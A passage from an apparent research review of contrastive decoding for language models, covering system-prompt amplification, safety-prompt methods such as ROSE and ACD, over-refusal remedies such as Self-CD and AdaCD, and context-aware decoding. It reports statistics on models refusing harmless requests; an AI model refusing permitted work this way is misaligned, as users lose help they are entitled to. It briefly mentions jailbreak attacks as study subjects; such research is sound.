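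The last term is prompt contrast at α = 2, with a neutral system prompt as the baseline.

The main test, Multifaceted-Bench, has 921 cases whose system prompts describe preferences about style, background knowledge, detail and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric written for each case. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, averaged 3.25 with ordinary generation, 3.43 with the scorer alone, 3.68 with contrast alone and 3.95 with both. Contrast improved the average more than the scorer did, and using both improved it by 0.70, slightly more than the 0.61 total of the separate gains.

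With the scorer on, the rating rose with the contrast weight, from 3.51 at 0.1 to 3.96 at 2, then fell to 3.89 at 3. These figures come from the 80% of cases that the researchers did not use to choose the settings. Setting the scorer's weight too high did more harm, as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the rating to 2.15.

Much of the improvement was not specific to the system prompt. The benchmark pairs each request with several system prompts, so Kim and colleagues could also grade answers with the rubric for a different prompt. Ordinary answers then scored 3.12 and SyRuP's scored 3.58, a lead of 0.46, compared with 0.70 under the right rubric. The rubrics may overlap, since different users can want some of the same things, but SyRuP probably also made the answers better in general. Answer length explains little of the lead, because adjusting for it reduced the 0.70 only to 0.66.

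The benefit was smaller in more capable models. Ordinary generation with Qwen3-14B scored 4.36, plain contrast 4.45 and SyRuP 4.52. On IFEval's checkable constraints, SyRuP scored 3.5 percentage points above plain contrast with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.0 points above it with Llama 3.1 8B, and the two tied with Llama 3.2 3B. None of these differences was statistically significant. The scorer's training examples came from the same family as Multifaceted-Bench, which gave it an advantage on that benchmark but not on IFEval.

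All methods did poorly at following developers' rules. On RealGuardrails, Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 16.7% of cases with ordinary generation, 17.6% with plain contrast and 23.0% with SyRuP.

### Conflicts over several turns

Plain contrast and SyRuP differed most when users repeatedly contradicted the system prompt. This test is part of IHEval, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used to test their method of removing the system prompt and the user's messages in turn. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built IHEval's rule-following tests by putting IFEval's formatting rules in the system prompt and incompatible rules in the user messages. In the multi-turn version, the conversation already contains an earlier request and reply.

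Kim and colleagues report these scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each score is the percentage of answers that met every system rule. GenARM, a comparison method, steers the model with a second trained model.

| Method | One turn, no conflict | One turn, conflict | Several turns, no conflict | Several turns, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 28.7 | 12.2 | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| OPAD | 37.0 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 6.1 |
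| GenARM | 40.7 | 19.2 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| SyRuP | 45.1 | 24.2 | 49.4 | 25.0 |

The appendix gives more detailed scores, but none for SyRuP with its scorer turned off. However, it describes the OPAD used here as the same model run with and without the system prompt at α = 1, which is plain prompt contrast. It helped in the first three columns and failed in the last.

This is probably because contrast amplifies the model's interpretation of an instruction without checking whether the answer follows it. Suppose the system prompt requires lower case, but the user asks for capitals and an earlier reply used them. If the model follows the latest request, both paths predict capitals, leaving little difference for contrast to amplify. This may have happened on TensorTrust. SyRuP's scorer compares each candidate directly with the system prompt, so it can still favour lower case.

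IHEval's results for larger models fit this account. Averaged over six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was 79.6% when nothing in the conversation conflicted with the system prompt. It fell to 59.5% when the earlier request and reply conflicted with the system prompt, and to 17.7% when the latest message did too. In 87% of rule-following errors, the model obeyed only the conflicting instruction. Zhang and colleagues added a written principle telling models to put the system prompt first, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy across all the conflict tests rose only from 14.0% to 17.1%, and GPT-4o did worse in several categories.

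Different settings may explain part of the gap between OPAD and SyRuP. SyRuP used twice the contrast strength. If the lower-case token has a probability of 5% with the system prompt and 1% without it, plain contrast raises it to 22% at α = 1 and 59% at α = 2, making it the most likely token. The OPAD version also considered only the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability with the system prompt. When capitals have a probability of 95%, that rule excludes the lower-case token before contrast can raise it, whereas SyRuP's ten candidates would probably include it. Running SyRuP with the scorer's weight at zero would show how much the scorer contributed.

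SyRuP's advantage in conversations of several turns also didn't carry over to SysBench, a Chinese multi-turn test. SyRuP satisfied the most individual constraints, but it scored lowest on the measure based on unbroken runs of successful turns, at 4.4%, compared with 6.8% for ordinary generation and 8.0% for plain contrast.

### Pairing opposite prompts

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a positive prompt for a behaviour and a negative prompt for its opposite, such as answering from a supplied document and answering from memory. It scores each token as log p_positive − γ log p_negative. A plausibility mask excludes tokens that are too unlikely under the positive prompt.

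This γ differs from the one in classifier-free guidance. When the model always takes the highest-scoring token, this γ corresponds to a contrast strength of α = γ / (1 − γ), because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. The standard setting of γ = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to α = 1.

Bi and colleagues began with cases where the instruction had nearly worked. In one, Llama 2 7B was told that France's official language is English, then asked for the official language of a French priest's country. The false statement and the positive prompt raised the logit for "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered the one for "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, which left "French" ahead by about half a point. Contrasting this prediction with the original one would put "English" ahead at any α above 0.08. Cases like this favour the method because the instruction has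 already closed most of the gap between the two logits.

Tests of PromptCD measured honesty, harmlessness and use of a supplied passage in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B chose the right answer 32.0% of the time with ordinary generation and 49.2% with PromptCD. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 46.9% to 55.0%.

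The harmlessness gains were larger. SafeEdit contains 1,350 attempts to get harmful content out of a model, and a trained classifier labels each reply safe or unsafe. This table shows the percentage of each model's replies labeled safe.

| Model | Ordinary generation | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.2 | 95.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.6 | 76.0 |

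These figures don't show how much of the gain came from contrast. The harmlessness test compares PromptCD with ordinary generation and with two methods that modify the model, but not with the positive prompt alone. Telling a model to refuse harmful requests might have produced much of the improvement with half the computation. A model that refused every request would also score well on this test.

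The passage test does include ordinary prompts for comparison. On questions from Natural Questions with altered passages, the better of two prompts raised the four models' average use of the passage from 51.7% to 76.2%, and PromptCD raised it to 81.3%. The prompt alone accounted for about five-sixths of PromptCD's gain. The share could be different for harmlessness, but this result is a reason not to credit the whole improvement to contrast.

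Moderate contrast worked best. For Llama 2 7B, the average harmlessness score, which also covers variations on the attacks, was 83.3% at γ = 0.2, 90.0% at 0.5 and 85.3% at 0.8. These settings correspond to contrast strengths of 0.25, 1 and 4. Scores for honesty and use of the passage were also highest at γ = 0.5.

### From short principles to constitutions

No published experiment appears to have amplified a full-length constitution, a long document that sets out how a model should behave in many situations. OPAD's dialogue principle is only five sentences long, and the system prompts in Multifaceted-Bench are each about a paragraph.

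Longer documents can be useful under ordinary prompting. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 constitutions for robots and found that longer ones tended to score higher. One with 32 lines and about 12,500 characters reached 82.3% agreement with the desired answers, compared with 58.6% without a constitution. Length may not explain the whole trend, because an automatic process that revised and merged constitutions also raised their scores.

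Models can violate a constitution even when it is in the prompt, and contrast might reduce these failures. In *Reflect* (2026), a Claude model given a constitution violated its principles in 47.3% of ratings on one safety dataset, a GPT model in 7.7% and a Mistral model in 4.0%. Having each model critique and revise its own answer lowered the rates to 13.3%, 3.5% and 2.9%. Unlike contrast, this method makes the model check a finished answer against the constitution.

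Results with short principles show that contrast can make a tone or role more pronounced, and that too much of it does harm. They tell us much less about documents in which only a few passages matter to each request. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) has the model explicitly assess which principles an answer violates, which it upholds weakly and which are irrelevant before deciding whether to revise. Contrast has no such step, so α multiplies the entire combined change that a long constitution makes to the next-token prediction, including any effect of irrelevant passages.

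*C3AI* (2025) measured how well individual principles pick out the answers people prefer, and found large differences even within Anthropic's constitution. Principles about neutrality and caution did worst. OPAD's second condition may therefore hold for some parts of a document and fail for others, even though a single α strengthens every part.

Constitutions also often require balance, which contrast can upset. Suppose a constitution requires a medical assistant to recommend seeing a doctor when symptoms could be serious, and this is appropriate in half of a set of similar cases. The model gives the recommendation 20% of the time without the constitution and 50% with it. Contrast raises the rate to 80% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2, even though the ordinary prompt already produced the right rate. A short instruction to sound like a poet doesn't have this problem because it sets no target rate.

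An informative test would delete one principle at a time from the baseline and keep the rest of the constitution in both paths, as Mu and colleagues did when they removed only the rules from a system prompt. It would also include requests where the deleted principle doesn't apply, to show whether contrast makes the model follow it anyway.

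## Safety instructions and unnecessary refusals

A model following safety instructions should refuse some requests and answer the rest, but contrast can make it refuse too many or too few. Some methods amplify a safety prompt so that models refuse harmful requests more often. Others reverse the calculation so that models refuse fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Subtracting an unsafe assistant

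In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested ROSE, an early method of the first kind, on open chat models. Its prompted path uses Llama 2's standard safety prompt, which asks for helpful answers free of harmful or illegal content. Its baseline path uses a reverse prompt describing a dishonest assistant that must answer every question and ignore moral and legal limits. When generating text, ROSE subtracts half of the baseline path's logits from the prompted path's and picks the highest-scoring token, which is equivalent to using a contrast strength of 1.

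The largest gain was on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, where Alpaca-13B's share of harmless answers rose from 60.3% to 74.3%. But in at least one case, most of the improvement came from the safety prompt itself. On a similar set, DangerousQA, Alpaca-7B gave harmless answers 25.0% of the time with no system prompt, 69.0% with the safety prompt and 76.5% with ROSE.

The reverse prompt didn't always need to describe anything unsafe. On CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour, Alpaca-7B scored 68.8% with ordinary generation and 72.5% with ROSE's unsafe reverse prompt. It scored 71.7% when that prompt was replaced with nonsense about a "pineapple-scented juggler", and 71.4% when it was replaced with no system prompt at all. On the English half of SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, the unsafe prompt raised accuracy slightly, from 60.2% to 60.7%, while the nonsense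 prompt lowered it to 59.6% and having no system prompt lowered it to 55.1%. Much of the gain on CValues therefore came from amplifying the safety prompt, whatever it was contrasted with, but only the unsafe prompt improved accuracy on both tests.

General ability held up, with MMLU scores moving by at most 0.2 points and ratings of answers to everyday instructions improving. However, neither test focuses on harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. XSTest does. It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, as well as 200 harmful questions. Zhong and colleagues used XSTest but published results only for the harmful questions.

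### Learning both prompts

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD) replaces the two handwritten prompts with learned ones (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*). A language model first converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ACD starts from the embeddings of a safety prompt and its opposite, then adjusts those numbers while keeping the model's own parameters fixed. The resulting "safeguarding prompt" and "adversarial prompt" need not correspond to any words. Training takes less than three minutes per model, according to an earlier version of the paper (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*).

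To make the training data, ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. A version of Llama 2 tuned without safety examples replied to each one under a safety prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt, which gave 600 pairs of instructions and replies. ChatGPT then labelled each reply as a refusal or an acceptance. The safeguarding prompt is trained to minimize

L = −E[log P(refusals of harmful requests)] − E[log(1 − P(answers to harmful requests))] − E[log P(replies to harmless requests)]

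where P is the probability the model gives each token of a reply and E is an average over tokens. The first term makes refusals of harmful requests more likely, the second makes compliance less likely, and the third preserves normal replies to harmless requests. For the adversarial prompt, refusals and answers swap places in the first two terms, and the third stays the same.

Because the third term is shared, the two prompts should lead to similar predictions on harmless requests and very different ones on harmful requests. Contrast would then leave responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged. The difference between the predictions therefore has some ability to separate the two kinds of request, but that ability comes from only 100 harmless instructions. A harmless request that sounds dangerous may be unlike any of them, and if the two predictions diverge on it, contrast will push the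 model towards refusing.

During generation, ACD multiplies the adversarial path's logits by 0.5 and subtracts them from the safeguarding path's logits. ROSE uses the same weight. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks, and ChatGPT judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the average percentage of harmless replies. The first three columns of results use the handwritten safety prompt on the prompted path.

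| Model | No contrast | Baseline without a system prompt | Baseline with an opposite prompt | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
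| Mistral-7B Instruct | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

ACD's total gain averages 21 percentage points. Plain contrast, with no system prompt on the baseline path, accounts for 14 of those points, and learning the prompts adds the other 7. The models with the least safety training gained the most.

Subtracting unsafe behaviour is not enough to make a model safe. When the researchers removed the safeguarding prompt but kept subtracting the adversarial one, the two uncensored Llama models gave harmless replies only 10% to 23% of the time on three benchmarks. Without a safeguarding prompt, these models already tend to comply with harmful requests, so there is little refusal to amplify.

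In the 2024 version, ACD also helped Mistral-7B resist two kinds of jailbreak, which are requests worded to get around safety training. Harmless replies rose from 21% to 75% against a role-play attack and from 44% to 96% against an attack that forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

### ACD's effect on ordinary helpfulness

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the models on ordinary tasks, using 100 instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 questions from TruthfulQA. These are the results without and with ACD.

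| Model | Preferred to text-davinci-003 (%) | Preferred to GPT-4 (%) | Truthful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 83 → 83 | 13 → 20 | 53 → 53 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 88 → 89 | 12 → 14 | 56 → 56 |
| Guanaco-7B | 92 → 85 | 29 → 26 | 47 → 45 |

Scores changed little on average. With only 100 items per test, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five to ten points, so Guanaco's seven-point drop could be real or due to chance. More importantly, few everyday instructions sound dangerous, so the test would probably miss a rise in unnecessary refusals.

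The risk is greatest in models with extensive safety training. ACD had little room to make Llama 2 7B Chat safer, because the model already gave harmless replies to at least 98% of requests on three benchmarks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* that this model is also among the most prone to unnecessary refusals.

### Running the contrast in reverse

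A typical unnecessary refusal is a model declining to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Shi and colleagues gave the harmless questions from XSTest to eight open models. Without a system prompt, the models refused about 21% of the questions on average. Adding a safety prompt raised the average to 37%, and Llama 2 7B Chat's rate rose from 38.0% to 54.4%.

The researchers traced part of the problem to individual words. They asked two models to classify questions as safe or unsafe and measured how much words such as "kill" influenced their answers. These words had a similar influence in harmful and harmless questions, and adding a safety prompt increased that influence.

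Their remedy, Self-CD, subtracts the safety prompt's effect:

guided logits = z_safety − w (z_safety − z_plain)

Here z_safety and z_plain are the logits with and without the safety prompt. This is the usual combination rule with a negative contrast strength, α = −w. At w = 1, the safety prompt's effect cancels out, and the refusal rates match those of a model without one. At the recommended w = 2.5, the method pushes the model away from what the safety prompt would have added. Llama 2 7B Chat's refusal rate fell to 10.0%, and the average across the eight models fell to 4.8%. At w = 3, refusals started rising again in the four models tested.

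The same difference can thus produce more refusals or fewer, depending on whether it is added or subtracted. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of refusing a request with a safety prompt and a 30% chance without one. Amplifying the difference at α = 1 raises the chance of refusal to 84%, while Self-CD at w = 2.5 lowers it to 6%. If a harmful request and a harmless one produce the same pair of predictions, no single setting can make the model refuse the first and answer the second, so something else has to determine which request is harmful.

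Shi and colleagues found that replies to harmful questions were nearly as safe with Self-CD as without it, but a later comparison on newer models found that they were clearly less safe with it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off as typical of attempts to reduce over-refusal.

### Choosing a direction for each request

AdaCD, short for Adaptive Contrastive Decoding, tries to avoid the trade-off by deciding at each token whether to add or subtract. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, named their paper after the system prompt it uses, which they chose to isolate refusal as completely as possible. AdaCD compares the model's predictions with and without this prompt:

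D = softmax(z_refuse − z_plain)

D is largest for the tokens that the refusal prompt makes most likely relative to the ordinary prediction. The score for each token is then

score = p_refuse ± 4.5 × D

Unlike ordinary prompt contrast, this formula uses probabilities instead of logits and starts from the prediction of a model that has been told to refuse. The model answers only if the subtraction pushes refusal tokens below the alternatives. AdaCD applies the subtraction only to the first few tokens of a reply, and a plausibility mask removes tokens with less than one hundredth of the top token's probability.

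The method adds D, which favours refusal, only when two conditions hold:

1. The refusal prompt's most likely token ranks high enough in the ordinary prediction. The measure is one divided by the token's rank, and it must be at least 0.9. Second place scores only 0.5, so in practice the token must rank first in both predictions.
2. The ordinary prediction is nearly as confident. The probability of its top token must be at least 0.9 times that of the refusal prompt's top token.

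Otherwise, AdaCD subtracts D. In effect, it treats a request as malicious if the ordinary model was already about to refuse it with confidence.

The researchers' example is a question about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Qwen3-8B began a refusal with the token "I", which had a probability of 60.8%, compared with 0.87% for "Kill" and 0.41% for "Sure". If the refusal prompt raised "I" to 95%, "I" would need at least 85.5% in the ordinary prediction to meet the second condition. Its 60.8% falls short, so AdaCD would subtract. At these probabilities, the mask would remove "Sure" but keep "Kill".

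### What AdaCD changed

Qi and colleagues tested three models on harmless requests from XSTest, ORBench and OKTest, and on malicious ones from XSTest, AdvBench and JailBench. They also tested Self-CD, which always subtracts. The table shows average refusal rates.

| Model | Harmless, ordinary (%) | Harmless, Self-CD (%) | Harmless, AdaCD (%) | Malicious, ordinary (%) | Malicious, Self-CD (%) | Malicious, AdaCD (%) |
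|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 99.3 | 91.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2 | 36.4 | 33.0 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 99.4 | 93.4 | 99.7 |
| Average | 29.5 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 99.5 | 93.1 | 99.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 10.35% and refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%, both measured in percentage points. The refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 29.5% to 19.2%, or by about a third. For malicious requests, the detailed results give a rise of 0.08 points rather than 0.13. Counting Llama 3's small decrease as zero would produce 0.13, which may be how the error arose. Either figure is too small to show an improvement in safety.

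The comparison with Self-CD is stronger evidence for choosing a direction. Self-CD, which always subtracts, reduced unnecessary refusals by 7.8 points but also reduced refusals of malicious requests by 6.3 points. AdaCD reduced unnecessary refusals somewhat more, without that loss. Most of its benefit came from ORBench, where Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests fell from 67.2% to 30.9%. All three models already refused fewer than 18% of XSTest's harmless questions, so they had less room to improve there.

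AdaCD's rule depends on the model's confidence reliably indicating whether a request is harmful. If a model confidently refuses a harmless request, AdaCD strengthens the refusal. This may be one reason Gemma 2 still refused 62.6% of ORBench's harmless requests, down from 78.7%. AdaCD can also make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, because it subtracts the refusal tokens when the model is less confident about refusing. These tests provide little evidence about that risk, because the models refused nearly all the malicious requests even without AdaCD.

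The danger would be greater in the weakly trained models that gained most from ACD. When such a model is most likely to comply with a harmful request, AdaCD's first condition fails and the method pushes it further towards compliance, whereas ACD would push it towards refusal. But ACD could also make the model refuse legitimate requests, as with off-topic questions, so a fair comparison would test both methods on the same models with both harmful and legitimate requests.

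## Making answers follow a supplied passage

Amplifying a supplied passage, much like amplifying a safety prompt, helps when the model would otherwise ignore the passage, but can do harm when the model already has the right answer. Question-answering systems often search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt, so that the model can use information that is private or newer than its training data. But the model may still answer from memory. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times the country had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct until the 2022 final.

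### Why models answer from memory

Training is part of the reason models ignore a supplied passage. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) found that models trained on less relevant passages tended to give the memorized answer instead of the one in the passage. Training on passages that always contained the answer reduced this. The same paper introduced the method behind NQ-Swap, now a standard test. NQ-Swap takes questions and Wikipedia passages from the Natural Questions (NQ) dataset and replaces the answer in each passage with another name, place or date. The resulting counterfactual passage contradicts what the model memorized, while an ordinary passage agrees with it.

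Models also rely more on memory for facts that were common in their training data, and they tend to keep the memorized answer when the prompt contains evidence on both sides, according to earlier findings cited in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). That paper locates the conflict between memory and prompt in attention heads in the later layers, which merge information from the two sources. Switching off a few of these heads may not reliably resolve the conflict. Research summarized in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that heads that favour the passage and heads that favour memory can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

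Real documents sometimes conflict with the answer a model would give without them and sometimes agree with it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), Llama 2 7B's answer without the passage conflicted with the passage on 54% of NQ questions, 82% of questions about news articles and 33% of TriviaQA questions. The larger Mixtral 8x7B had fewer conflicts on all three. A useful method therefore has to work in both cases, without advance information about which one applies.

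### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) computes its baseline prediction from the question without the passage, so the baseline represents the model's memory. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for questions where the passage conflicts with that memory and α = 0.5 for summaries. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, without and with CAD, for the largest model tested in each family. In MemoTrap, the model is told to give a proverb an unusual ending, such as "early" after "Better late than", and CAD amplifies that instruction.

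| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ, ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

The gains on both conflict tests grew with model size across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models rely more on memory.

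FLAN-T5 was the only instruction-tuned family in the test and the only one that lost accuracy on ordinary passages. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to its training on NQ. A more general explanation is that the other models used all passages poorly, so amplification helped them everywhere, while FLAN-T5 already used passages well and had more correct answers to lose. Current chat models also use passages well without amplification.

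CAD also improved summaries of news articles. On one dataset, it raised LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic measure of factual accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8. The baseline was random sampling, which sometimes picks unlikely words, so part of the improvement may have come from CAD making such words rarer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, always chose the most likely token instead. They used the same dataset but a different measure of factual consistency, on which Llama 3 70B scored 91.4 without CAD and 91.0 with it.

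### How contrast breaks a correct answer

Suppose only two answers are likely. The model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 from the question alone and 0.7 with the passage, perhaps because the passage also mentions a plausible rival. Ordinary generation would usually get this right. At α = 1, the right answer's weight is 0.7²/0.9 = 0.54 and the rival's is 0.3²/0.1 = 0.90, so the right answer's probability falls to about 0.38. The rival becomes the more likely answer once α exceeds about 0.63. A plausibility mask set at one tenth of the top probability doesn't remove the rival, because its probability of 0.3 is far above the cutoff of 0.07.

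*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where CAD made a correct answer wrong. A passage on the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team mentions its "two longest winning streaks", the longer of which was 111 games. When asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 111 without CAD but answered "two" with it.

Wang and colleagues built a counterpart to NQ-Swap to measure this kind of damage. They asked Llama 3 70B 500 questions without passages, then edited each question's passage to contain the model's answer, so that the two didn't conflict. CAD lowered accuracy on these questions from 88.2% to 64.0%, while raising it on NQ-Swap from 51.6% to 79.6%. CAD also reordered the 20 most likely tokens about as much when the passage agreed with the model's answer as when it conflicted.

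Some of CAD's output in these tests didn't answer the question. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, the model described a police officer's record climb, which the passage also mentions. A plausibility mask, which the CAD formula lacks, might have prevented some of these failures.

An overall average can hide the losses. In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) separated NQ questions by whether the passage conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. For Llama 2 13B, CAD raised accuracy from 38.5% to 40.5% on conflicting questions and lowered it from 73.1% to 67.5% on the others. Because most questions were conflicting, the smaller gain offset the larger loss, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 46.5% to 46.8%.

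### Adapting the contrast to each token

Several methods try to apply strong contrast only where the passage and memory conflict.

**AdaCAD**, from Wang and colleagues, sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. If P and Q are the predictions with and without the passage and M is their average, the divergence is

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is the KL divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. On average, the largest α within an answer was 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on the questions without conflict, where accuracy held at 86.4%. For longer texts, the researchers never let α fall below 0.3, because the two predictions often start out nearly the same.

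Averaged over four models, AdaCAD raised accuracy by 13.1 points on NQ-Swap and by 0.2 on five other datasets. CAD raised it by 22.8 points on NQ-Swap but lowered it by 18.6 on the other five. AdaCAD therefore avoids most of CAD's losses, but it improves little on ordinary generation outside NQ-Swap's artificial conflicts.

**COIECD**, from Yuan and colleagues, decides token by token whether to apply contrast. The idea is that text which agrees with a model's knowledge should be about as surprising as the model expects. The method compares how surprising each token is given the passage, −log p_prompted, with the entropy of the baseline prediction, which is its average surprise. Tokens outside a permitted band count as conflicting. The scores are

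- inside the band: log p_baseline + α (log p_prompted − log p_baseline)
- outside the band: log p_prompted + α (log p_prompted − log p_baseline)

At the recommended α = 1, the score inside the band is log p_prompted, as in ordinary generation, and the score outside the band is the same as CAD's.

The baseline entropy has no effect in the published formula because it is the same for every token and cancels when a softmax rescales the results. The result depends only on the prediction with the passage. At the recommended setting, the leading tokens receive contrast when a second token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability. A token that is far ahead of the rest keeps its ordinary score. COIECD therefore mainly checks whether more than one token is still likely once the model has the passage.

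**CoCoA**, from Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, adds measures of confidence. It considers how far the two predictions differ, how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty, and how far the top token leads the second once the passage is present. From these it calculates a weight λ between 0 and 1 and scores each token as

λ log p_prompted + (1 − λ) log p_baseline

As written, CoCoA mixes the two predictions with a contrast strength of λ − 1, which is never above zero, so it never amplifies the passage beyond its ordinary effect. The printed formula for λ also contradicts the text, because it lowers the passage's weight as conflict increases instead of raising it.

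If both predictions favour the memorized answer over the passage's answer, so does any mixture of them. Yet Khandelwal and colleagues report that accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 47.8% to 79.2% for Llama 3 8B, so their software probably computes something other than a mixture. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, later tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured a much smaller rise, from 50.6% to 53.0%. They also found that CoCoA's released software prevents the model from ending its answer in the first few tokens, which can spoil short answers.

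**No-Worse CAD**, Tao and Agrawal's own method, uses contrast as a last resort. At each token it takes the first of these options that applies:

1. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.3 and the top token without the passage leads by at least 0.30, use the prediction without the passage.
2. If the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, use the ordinary prediction with the passage.
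3. Otherwise, apply a contrast method such as CAD or CoCoA.

The last option handled only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it hardly changed the results in a small test. Nearly all the benefit came from switching between the two ordinary predictions.

The next table shows four of the methods applied to the example above and to two invented conflicts. Each figure is the probability, in percent, of the answer the passage supports.

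| Situation | With passage | Without passage | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD | COIECD | No-Worse CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage agrees with memory but mentions a rival | 70 | 90 | 38 | 69 | 38 | 90 |
| Passage contradicts memory and nearly wins | 45 | 2 | 97 | 65 | 97 | 2 |
| Passage contradicts memory and has little effect | 15 | 1 | 76 | 17 | 15 | 1 |

AdaCAD preserves the correct answer when the passage agrees with the model's memory and corrects the answer when the two compete closely, but it does almost nothing when the passage has little effect on the model. The divergence is 0.05 in the first case and 0.06 in the last, although the first answer should be preserved and the last needs strong correction. No rule based on divergence alone can therefore treat both correctly. No-Worse CAD has the same problem more severely, because it discards the passage in all three cases.

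Later methods add more signals. For example, *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) handles several retrieved documents at once and distinguishes between support from a document and confidence in a token.

### The six-model comparison

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues compared all of these approaches except CoCoA on four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They chose each method's settings on separate questions. The counterfactual tests were NQ-Swap and the multiple-choice FaithEval. The ordinary tests were the original NQ passages, SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia paragraphs) and HotpotQA, which mixes two relevant paragraphs with up to eight irrelevant ones. The score is accuracy for multiple choice and, for the rest, F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Compute is measured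 as the number of tokens processed relative to plain sampling.

| Method | Counterfactual | Ordinary | Mean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 1.00 |
| Strict written instruction | 62.5 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 1.03 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 67.7 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 1.18 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 1.18 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 1.18 |
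| CAD with an unrelated passage as baseline | 66.1 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 2.00 |
| Contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage | 66.0 | 74.7 | 70.4 | 2.01 |
| Strict instruction and CAD | 69.9 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 1.71 |

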